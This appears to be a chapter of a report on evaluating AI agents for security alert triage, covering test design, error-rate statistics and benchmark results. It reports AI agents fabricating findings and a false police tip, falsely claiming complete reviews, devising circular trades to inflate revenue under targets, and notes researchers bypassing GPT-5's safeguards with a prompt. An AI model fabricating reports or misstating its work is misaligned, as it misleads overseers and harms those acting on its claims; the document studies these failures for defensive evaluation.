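Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other fields where machine learning had succeeded. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. An agent has a better chance than the detectors they studied of working out whether an unusual login is an attack, because it can look up a travel booking or a change record. But if it only explains at length that the login was the first from that country, the reader learns nothing beyond the original alert.

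### What did earlier tests of detectors get wrong?

The operator in the running example was lucky to have reliable error rates. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried to measure such rates for detectors funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) wrote that he knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation, but he doubted that the results would hold outside the laboratory.

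Privacy made it hard to use real traffic, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic for an imaginary air force base. McHugh mainly objected that nobody had shown that this traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless rubbish, such as malformed messages and sudden floods from badly written software, and he found no sign that the laboratory had included it. He also estimated that the artificial traffic averaged only tens of kilobits a second, whereas an engineering school with about 1,000 machines carried around ten megabits a second. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, and the same detector could produce ten to a hundred times as many on a busier network.

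The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The laboratory used similar numbers from each of its main categories, although in practice simple probes were by far the most common. The mix can greatly change the share of attacks an agent catches. Suppose an agent catches 99% of probes but only half of the intrusions that use stolen passwords. It will catch about 94% of attacks in a test with 90 probes and 10 of these intrusions, but about 55% in a test with 10 probes and 90 intrusions.

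McHugh also asked what the percentages were measured against. DARPA wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but hadn't specified whether that meant 0.1% of packets, sessions or something else. The same ambiguity can make an agent look better than it is. An agent that raises 12 false alarms on 1,000 harmless alerts has a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, but if those alerts came from a million log lines, a salesperson could report the rate as 0.0012%.

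He showed that nobody had checked whether the artificial data distorted the results, but not that it had. He accepted without reservation the finding that the research systems, like commercial products, were very poor at detecting new attacks. Axelsson noticed that false alarms hadn't increased in the tests with new attacks, and suspected that this was because the harmless traffic was the same as before. A test that changes only the attacks may therefore give a fair indication of how many attacks a system will miss but underestimate its false alarms.

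Today's tests of agents have some of the same weaknesses. In the sample behind the running example, three rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts, so the 1.2% mainly describes how one system handled three kinds of alert. *TRIAGE-CPG* counted a file as harmless only if no antivirus product had flagged it, and as malicious only if at least ten had. It left out the files in between, although real queues contain such doubtful cases.

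### Measuring an agent with planted incidents

Operators can avoid many of these problems by testing the agent on their own systems. The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate. Investigators look into the agent's alarms anyway, and nearly all alerts are harmless, so the rate is close to the number of alarms they reject divided by the total number of alerts. Any mistakes the investigators make will carry over into the estimate.

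The miss rate is much harder to measure, because usually nobody rechecks the alerts the agent closed. As with Anthropic's transcripts, a random sample of those alerts would probably contain no misses, even if the agent were poor at detecting attacks.

The operator can instead plant incidents. An authorised tester imitates an attack, for example by having a dummy employee account sign in from an unfamiliar country and start forwarding harmless mail. The tester records what happened and when. The agent and the analysts on duty aren't told about the test, but a few managers are, so that they can stop anyone from shutting down a real system in response. The agent passes if a responsible person receives its report within the required time.

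Staging the activity is better than inserting a ready-made alert into the queue, which tests only the agent's triage. Staged activity also tests whether the log arrives, whether a rule fires and whether the alert reaches someone on a weekend. The operator should record which of these steps failed, to avoid blaming the agent for an alert it never received. The operator should also leave the planted incidents out when calculating the base rate.

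*Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, 2001) described LARIAT, a related test bed from Lincoln Laboratory meant for operational users as well as researchers. Destructive attacks are safer to run on a test bed, but McHugh's doubts about artificial traffic apply there too.

Planted incidents cover only attacks that the testers know how to imitate, so the agent's results on them probably overstate how well it would catch a new kind of attack. The agent may also recognise that an incident is planted. If every dummy account has "test" in its name, the agent may learn from past cases to treat that word as a sign of an attack, or as a reason to ignore one.

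### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the agent catches all of the first 100 planted incidents. An agent with a true miss rate of 3% would do that about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.048, so the operator can't confidently rule out a miss rate of about 3%. After n tests without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. It takes about 300 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

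A small test can still expose a bad agent. An agent that misses 40% of attacks has only a 0.6% chance of catching ten in a row, so a test of ten attacks is worth running. But an agent that catches all ten could still miss 26% of attacks.

Published results need the same caution. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 caught four of five attacks, which is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. It raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts across the paper's two sets, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%. If one alert in 10,000 were real, a model with that false-alarm rate would be right in only about 0.3% of its alarms, even if it caught every attack. An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate much more precisely from its own queue, because a large SOC may see tens of thousands of harmless alerts in a day.

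These limits assume that the tests are independent and resemble the attacks the operator expects. If a tester repeats one imitation attack 100 times, the result may show only that the agent handles that one case. The operator learns more if the tester varies the type of attack, the account, the machine and the time of day, and reports each important type separately. That takes many more tests, so the operator may have to accept wide margins of error for the rarer types.

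The results also apply only to the agent tested. Tsegai and colleagues ran their system on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks, using five different open-weight models with the same instructions and tools. The system caught five attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and all 54 with Gemma4 31B. Model size was a poor predictor of performance, since the best balance of catches and false alarms came from Qwen3.5 9B, which is much smaller than three of the others.

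Gemma4 missed the fewest attacks, but it also raised false alarms on about 13% of the harmless alerts. If one alert in 10,000 were a real attack, fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms would be true. A new model can make all-clears more reliable and alarms far less so, so an operator needs to measure both again after changing models.

McHugh expected evaluations of commercial detectors to be out of date within months, because the products kept changing. The company that hosts a language model may replace it just as often, and a new prompt, log format or set of rules can also change the results. After any such change, an operator could immediately run ten or twenty planted incidents to check for a collapse like the one with Llama 3.1 8B, and then add more over the following weeks. Successes from before the change shouldn't count towards the new total.

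## Why do agents report attacks that did not happen?

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, reporting a sighting that had not happened. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case." It included a false recollection of seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and a request for the police to make contact.

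An Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder is an unusually clear case of a fabricated report, although it concerned a crime rather than a cyber incident. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms, and this page had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a passage in which Anthropic acknowledged that the page gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have contacted the supposed witness.

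*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached the police centre that vets such information. The police didn't explain why, so we can't tell whether a more complete false tip would have got through. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

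### Filling in the form

Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A tip form is meant for reporting what a witness saw, but a language model trained on many witness accounts can write another even when it has nothing to report. The phrase "matching the description" supports this explanation, because it is common in crime reports but made no sense on a page without a description.

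Incident reports conventionally include a timeline, a list of affected machines and a severity rating. If a template has a field for evidence of compromise, an agent may fill it in because the field is there.

The same thing seems to have happened to curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Outsiders send its maintainers reports of vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, dissects a report that an AI made up. It attributed the flaw to a function that didn't exist, and included an invented debugging session, crash and set of processor register contents. A genuine report would contain the same kinds of detail, so the detail was no reason to believe this one.

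This explanation is plausible but untested. Anthropic says its view of the Philadelphia case may change with further analysis. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving a model the same form on many pages with nothing to report, with and without a "nothing to report" option, and comparing how many reports it invents.

### Pressure to produce findings

An agent told to find something may report a find when there is none. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to do most of the work of breaking into organisations. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results before they could use them. A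 defender's agent that made the same errors would raise false alarms. Anthropic did not test what caused the errors, so pressure to find something is only a likely explanation.

Some evidence comes from SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, which includes 229 questions about 25 incidents. GPT-5 answered far more of them correctly than GPT-4o, but it almost never said that it couldn't find an answer. It gave up on only 0.4% of the questions, compared with about 26% for GPT-4o. About three-quarters of GPT-5's failures were wrong answers, compared with about two-fifths of GPT-4o's. In most of its other failures, GPT-5 ran out of turns.

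The wording of a request can add to the pressure to report an attack. In one SIABench example, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini which network address was responsible for a port scan. The model looked at which machines had exchanged traffic and wrongly named the victim. When they first asked whether there was any evidence of a scan, it counted connections to each port and named the right machine. This is only one example, and a scan had taken place. A stronger test would ask the leading question when there had been no scan. The researchers also found that removing hints from a question could make it harder, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another example. Even so, an operator should ask an agent whether anyone has misused the accountant's login before asking who did.

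Newer models can also respond badly to targets. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or profit, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. The test didn't involve security, but it gives some reason not to judge an agent by the number of threats it finds.

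At curl, much of the pressure to report was on people, because the project used to pay for valid reports. Some reporters used AI to produce invalid ones. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He then tried public shaming, which helped somewhat.

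Curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that it returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payment.

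The invented reports have since almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, dated the change to the spring and described AI-assisted reports as "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. The improvement followed the end of the bounty, but models were getting better at the same time, so Curl's experience doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Mistaking an ordinary fault for an attack

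*Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business after ten days without a sale, according to CBS News. It then noticed that its account was still being charged a $2 fee and concluded that someone was stealing from it. Within the simulation, it reported an "unauthorized automated seizure of funds" to the FBI's cybercrime division.

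The agent's figures were consistent. It reported that $24 had been stolen at $2 a day, which is 12 days of fees, and that the remaining $476 was under attack. But it wrongly believed that it had closed the business, so it mistook the routine daily fee for theft.

Later events seemed to confirm the theft. When the simulation sent its standard instruction to continue the mission, the agent recorded an attempt to access a terminated business and said it had blocked the attempt. To find the error, someone had to check whether the business had actually closed, because checking the agent's arithmetic would not have exposed it.

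A triage agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose an out-of-date calendar shows that the accountant is on leave when she is working. The agent could then attribute each file she opens to an intruder. A long list of these files would make its report look stronger, even though every entry depended on the same calendar error.

The Vending-Bench transcript documents this mechanism well because a reader can follow the error from one message to the next. It doesn't show how common the error is, and the model it records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date. In *CoffeeBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra combined high margins with high sales over 90 simulated days, so current models are much better at keeping a business going. We can't infer from this how they would explain an unexpected fee.

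### Lacking local knowledge

An agent can observe everything correctly and still raise a false alarm. It might have done so when traffic surged because of a new tool that nobody had mentioned to the SOC.

The reports curl recently received show how much observations and verdicts can differ. The project had enrolled in OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches important open-source software for vulnerabilities. The first email from the service arrived on 5 November and reported 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

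The maintainers accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner found a real defect in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but correctly labeled it a vulnerability in only five (11%).

Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends partly on how people use the program and what its developers promise. In his October slides, Stenberg called AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. The scanner's results fit that judgment, although curl had also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. That change alone would have led an agent that knew only last year's standard to overstate some findings.

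Missing local knowledge has the broadest support of the four mechanisms, because it appears both in interviews with analysts and in curl's count of real reports. A more capable model won't necessarily solve this problem, because if only a colleague knows why an activity is harmless, the agent must ask that colleague.

### How often do models mistake harmless alerts for attacks?

SIABench, published in March 2026, measured false alarms and misses for four models. The researchers ran two widely used intrusion detection systems, Snort and Suricata, over recorded network traffic from two public datasets and selected 135 of the resulting alerts, 55 from attacks and 80 from harmless traffic. Each model received an alert with about 10,000 packets of the traffic around it, could run analysis tools, and had to decide whether the alert was a true or false positive.

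The table combines the results from both datasets.

| Model | False alarms on 80 harmless alerts | Misses on 55 real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 (9%) | 1 (2%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 12 (15%) | 4 (7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 (43%) | 8 (15%) |

GPT-4o-mini was worse than the other models at telling attacks from harmless traffic. The researchers suggest that it was biased towards treating alerts as genuine, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model that was only too suspicious should have missed fewer attacks than the others, and GPT-4o-mini missed the most. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may differ more in caution than in this ability, since GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms and Claude missed fewer attacks, but the numbers are small.

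Fabrication also seems to be less of a problem in the stronger models. In the benchmark's longer investigations, fabricated answers were among the three main causes of failure for two of the smaller Llama 3.1 models and for o3-mini, but not for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those last two models more often ran a wrong command or carried an early mistake into later questions.

The triage test probably understates false alarms in a working SOC. Its harmless alerts came from traffic that the datasets label as benign, and the models could judge most of them from the traffic alone. A SOC also gets alerts from harmless activity that looks just like an attack, such as a port scan the company hired a contractor to run.

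GPT-5's safeguards flagged some of the defensive questions as policy violations, so the researchers used a prompt designed to bypass the safeguards. An operator without that prompt might have received refusals instead of such accurate verdicts.

### Does dividing the work among agents help?

*CORTEX* compared its team of cooperating agents with a single model that saw only the alert and with a single agent that had the same tools. The test data came from several thousand investigations in real SOCs, each labelled as needing action or not.

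The single model without tools had a false-positive rate of 29.8%. With tools, the rate was 24.9%, and with the work divided it was 14.2%.

The paper's figures for this rate appear to be ordinary false-alarm rates, although its definition, read literally, describes the share of closed alerts that should have been escalated, which would measure misses. All three systems faced the same alerts, so the share needing action must have been the same for each. The other published scores give a consistent share, about 39%, only if the figures are ordinary false-alarm rates. In that case, the scores also imply that CORTEX missed about 22% of the alerts that needed action and the single agent with tools missed about 31%. CORTEX therefore seems to have reduced both kinds of error, even though it escalates an alert whenever any one workflow does, which should make false alarms more likely.

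Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. CORTEX used almost six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the single agent with tools and queried company systems more than twice as often. Its agents also followed detailed criteria for each kind of alert. For example, one procedure escalates two logins more than 500 miles apart if nobody could have traveled that far in the time between them. A single agent with the same criteria and as much time might have done as well. The printed instructions specify gpt-5-mini, a small model, and a stronger model might gain less from dividing the work. Several CORTEX authors work for Fluency Security, a company that sells security monitoring.

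Fixed criteria can also cause false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, a company adds a user with administrator powers. An agent looks her up in the directory, confirms that she is an administrator and escalates the alert, following a procedure that doesn't include checking whether anyone approved the appointment. If she were a new member of the IT department, the alarm would be false even though every observation in the report was correct. Adding more agents wouldn't help unless one of them could see the approval.

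### When false alarms come in floods

Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. They could send early signature-based detectors harmless traffic that resembled many different attacks. The resulting alarms could overload the detector or hide the alarm for a real attack.

An agent that investigates each alert is slower than those detectors and costs more to run. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert. If an attacker added 10,000 harmless alerts to the queue, one copy of the system would need more than 17 days to process them. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the operator would still pay for about 236 million tokens. At CORTEX's measured false-alarm rate, analysts would receive about 1,400 extra escalations. Dismissing these at ten minutes each would take roughly 240 hours, and some analysts would probably start dismissing alarms unread.

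The agent could instead group similar alerts and investigate one from each group. This would defeat a crude flood of decoys, and a language model may be better than a fixed rule at recognising variations on the same trick. But an attacker could make the real intrusion resemble the decoys, so that the agent grouped it with them and closed them all together.

A large number of security reports can burden maintainers even when most are accurate and nobody intends harm, as happened at curl. The project was receiving more than one report a day in May 2026 and about ten a day by late October, when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that he had spent most of the week sorting them. Each takes hours or days to assess, and some are duplicates because several people run the same tools. Better reports can take longer, because a maintainer can quickly dismiss an obvious invention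 but has to study a plausible claim.

The flood of reports changed how curl handles vulnerabilities. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and has kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that more than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Publishing the minor reports lets outsiders help assess them, but it also shows attackers the flaws before they are fixed.

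A security operations centre can reserve its analysts' immediate attention for the most serious alerts, but it would need its own way of judging severity. An agent under pressure to get a response might label every alert critical, as people hoping for a large reward did with every report when curl still paid for them.

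## Why do agents say all is well when it is not?

Before closing an alert, an agent usually searches for other signs of an attack. It may then give a false all-clear because the search was too narrow, even if it describes the search accurately. It may also report checks that it never ran.

ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark Tsegai and colleagues built from recorded company telemetry, tests how well agents search. Unlike SIABench, which supplied the relevant network traffic with each alert, it gives the agent only the alert, and the agent must decide what else to look up. The agent can fetch related alerts, search for a user or a network address, count alerts over time and look for unusual patterns. It must then close or escalate the alert.

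The researchers gave five agents the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the recorded attack. All five agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and had the same search tools, but they organised the work differently. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are inferred from the study's published totals.

| Agent | How it works | Attack alerts it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) |
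| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each one in the light of earlier results | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) |
| CoVe (Chain-of-Verification) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its decision | 158 (70%) |

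Using more tokens didn't help. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens per alert and missed the fewest attacks, while CoVe used about 33,000 and missed the most. The agents could have caught most of the attacks with these tools, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one of the five agents. An operator who escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have missed 12% of the attacks, but would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

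### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an agent investigating the accountant's login searches the mail server's log for her account between 02:00 and 03:00. The thief signed in at 03:12, so the search finds nothing. The agent reports, accurately, that it found no suspicious activity, and closes the alert.

The agents in the study often wrongly closed attack alerts when their searches returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of these alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

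In 1,148 investigations, the five agents found no records and closed the alert. Attacks accounted for 211 of these, or 18.4%, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed this way was no less likely to be an attack than the average alert in the sample. When an agent found at least one record before closing an alert, it was wrong about 9% of the time. This difference would be hard to see in a real queue because attacks are rare there.

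The agents chose their own searches, so the comparison doesn't prove that empty results caused the misses. Some attacks may have left fewer traces and been harder to recognise anyway. But a later system from the same researchers, using the same tools, retrieved at least one record in every attack investigation, so there were records to find.

Empty searches account for only 211 of the 602 misses, about a third. In the rest, the agent had found something. Escalating every alert after an empty search would have caught those 211 attacks but also raised 937 false alarms. A better response is to try a different search, with a wider time window or another identifier. ReAct could do this, but it seems to have treated each further empty result as more evidence of safety. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results.

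A broken tool can also return nothing. If a log server times out and the search tool passes on an empty list, the agent can't tell whether the search failed or nothing happened. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites research in which an explicit error message stopped agents from fabricating results after a tool failed. It also points out that a search tool can't send such a message if it can't detect the failure, as when its index lacks the relevant document.

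*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that software label each required piece of evidence as found, searched for without a match, impossible to look up, or out of date. Unless the agent has found every required item, it must withhold its conclusion or escalate, and name what is missing. The operator decides in advance which sources are complete enough for an empty result to count as evidence that something is absent. For example, a complete list of mail-forwarding rules with no entry for the accountant shows that her account has none, but an empty search of a log that has lost Sunday's records doesn't show that nothing happened on Sunday.

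### Why did self-review make the decisions worse?

In the study, asking an agent to check its work for such errors introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

The Self-Refine agent mostly erred by raising false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, while the CoVe agent mostly erred by withdrawing correct ones. CoVe caught 121 attacks before its review but only 67 afterwards, which raised its miss rate from 46% to 70%.

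Both reviews picked out mistakes better than chance. The published totals imply that Self-Refine reversed about 14% of its wrong decisions and 7% of its right ones. But roughly nine in ten of its decisions were already right, so the review introduced more errors than it fixed. In a queue where attacks are rarer and an agent is right even more often, a review would have to be even more selective to do any good.

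Self-Refine also made 74 of its 95 reversals without retrieving another record, so it was usually reinterpreting what it had already read.

The agents took no more care before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again. For each agent, the average number of searches before the two decisions differed by no more than 25%. Four of the five made fewer successful searches before closing; ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating. That gap partly reflects the fact that agents were more likely to close an alert when they found nothing, so the total number of searches is better evidence that they didn't look harder before closing.

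### A verdict, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among three language-model agents and an ordinary program.

An agent called the Strategist reads the alert and chooses up to five searches. The program runs them and writes the results to a ledger, where the system can add entries but can't change earlier ones. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed. The Strategist must then commit to a verdict and cite the entries that support it.

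A second agent, the Adversary, sees this verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same reasoning. It can agree with the verdict, or object that the evidence contradicts it or that a particular piece of evidence is missing. The Judge weighs the verdict and any objection against the ledger. It then decides the case or orders another round of searches, telling the Strategist what to look for. After three rounds, it must decide.

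The Judge applies a stricter test to closing an alert than to escalating one. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while closing requires either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify stopping. A search that finds nothing is not enough on its own.

In one case, an employee logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist declared an attack with 95% confidence because the logins seemed too fast for a person. The Adversary objected that every login had succeeded and came from the same internal address, as would happen if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge agreed and correctly closed the alert.

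AIDA, the source of the error rates in the running example, missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% a perfect system would have sent, and only 12 of these were false alarms. The five original agents sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. AIDA took about 13 seconds per alert and cost about 11 cents, so a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 daily.

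### What produced the improvement?

The drop in misses probably didn't come from the debate among the agents. The researchers removed parts of AIDA and tested what was left on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The Strategist alone missed four of those 54, the same number as the full system, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but it was always clearing a harmless alert, so it never caught an attack alert that the Strategist had dismissed.

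Much of the gain may therefore come from the Strategist's instructions, which are to treat closing an alert as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones find little. They also include warnings that the absence of related events doesn't make an alert harmless, and that in a scan the alert itself may contain the only sign of an attack. The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, so the instructions may work better there than elsewhere. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would show how much they achieve without the rest of the system. If they account for most of the gain, an operator could get most of it just by changing the prompt.

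### Were the missed alerts worth escalating?

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from someone scanning a website, either guessing the names of hidden directories or looking for weaknesses in WordPress, the software that ran the site. Public websites get such scans all the time, and an analyst might reasonably ignore them. The 40% miss rate of the best of the five agents therefore doesn't mean that it would miss 40% of break-ins.

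Still, the agents weren't consistently ignoring scans. Direct-Prompt escalated 72% of attack alerts when it had found some records and 20% when it had found none. This objection therefore weakens the headline miss rate more than it weakens the finding about empty searches.

AIDA's 3.1% deserves the same caution. It missed four of the five attack alerts that didn't involve scanning the website, including one of the two that concerned privilege escalation. Five alerts are too few to give a miss rate, but we can infer little from the low overall figure about the later and more dangerous stages of an attack. Some of AIDA's seven misses may have been unavoidable, since three concerned log lines that matched harmless ones exactly, apart from the time and a process number.

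The researchers tested the five original agents on only this recording, but they also ran AIDA on a second, which included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts there, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 25%. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the scanner had tried only once. The search returned only the original alert, which added no new evidence, but the Adversary and the Judge accepted it as enough.

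### Do newer models search better?

Evidence on newer models comes from other tests, none of which measures quite the same thing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed few attacks in the alert test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, but they were given the relevant traffic. Even GPT-4o-mini, which is older and smaller than GPT-4.1, missed a far smaller share in that test than any of the five agents did. The comparison is rough because the attacks were different, but it suggests that finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty.

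*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested several 2026 models as agents that had to search a company's logs themselves to answer 31 questions about two simulated attacks on it. The logs were in Splunk, a widely used SIEM. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually answered 97.8% correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 96.8% and Claude Fable 5 95.7%, so these models can navigate security logs.

But the agents knew that an attack had taken place, and they received a hint after each wrong answer. For 23 of the questions, they also received findings from earlier in the investigation. An agent may stop looking much sooner if it doesn't know there is something to find. The data have also been public for years, and some models could answer many of the questions without seeing the logs.

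Agents do much worse without such a starting point. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chona and colleagues in which agents must find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. The frontier models they tested did very badly.

Newer models still tend to stop too early. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 175 cases in which they should investigate a request and discover why they must not act. In one kind of task, the agent must check whether a charge really is a duplicate before refunding it. An agent passed only if it completed the required checks and took no action. Claude Opus 5 passed 63.4% of the cases and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, each running in its developer's own coding software. When they only had to judge a proposed action from a fixed description, they were right 97.7% and 96.5% of the time.

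Closing an alert properly is a similar task, because the agent must establish that no action is needed. The cases came from fields such as customer service, finance and infrastructure, so the pass rates don't carry over directly to a SOC. They do suggest that current models make sound decisions once they have the facts, but often stop gathering facts too soon.

### Unsupported and fabricated all-clears

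Suppose an agent runs one search for the accountant's account and reports, "I found no sign of misuse." That is true, but one search isn't enough to support an all-clear. If the agent says it reviewed all her sign-ins for the past month, it has made up the review behind its all-clear. Both reports could still be right that nobody misused the account, so learning later that she was on holiday wouldn't show whether the agent had done its job.

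*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a test for unsupported all-clears. The tester specifies where an agent should look before saying that something didn't happen, and a program compares that list with the searches the agent made. A correct "no" earns only 30% of the marks, and the searches earn the rest. In one of Flynt's case studies on agents' use of evidence, an agent never retrieved the document on which its answer depended. Two leading models read the answer and scored it at least 0.85 out of 1, but the program gave it zero.

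*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured fabrication by comparing 12 models' reports on five reviewing tasks with records of what the models had done. One task was a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and four planted flaws, such as code that stored full payment-card numbers. The files would have filled only 3.5% of the smallest model's working memory, so every model had room to read them all.

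The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the skipped files in its report. The table shows how all the runs ended for four of the models.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
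|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |

The false claims hid real omissions. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted flaws, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look further.

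An agent could open a file without checking it. In one task, agents had to vet mathematical proofs that contained planted errors. Some restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, then certified that they had checked every line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of reading the proof on the page. An agent reviewing a familiar kind of server configuration could likewise describe the standard settings instead of the real ones.

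An operator can't use these rates to predict how often a triage agent will lie about its work. The researchers made the tasks long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Investigating a single alert usually involves far less reading. Searching a month of logs after a break-in is closer to the tasks in the study, and a false claim of completeness would do the most damage there.

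When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the share of runs that misled the reader fell from about 46% to 30%, because more reviews were complete. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report concealed the gap 94% of the time, up from 81%. More capable models disclosed gaps no more often than weaker ones from the same developer.

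Training may be part of the cause. If the people or programs that grade a model see only its final report, a confident claim of success can earn a better grade than an admission that the work is unfinished. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for why o3, its 2025 reasoning model, made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

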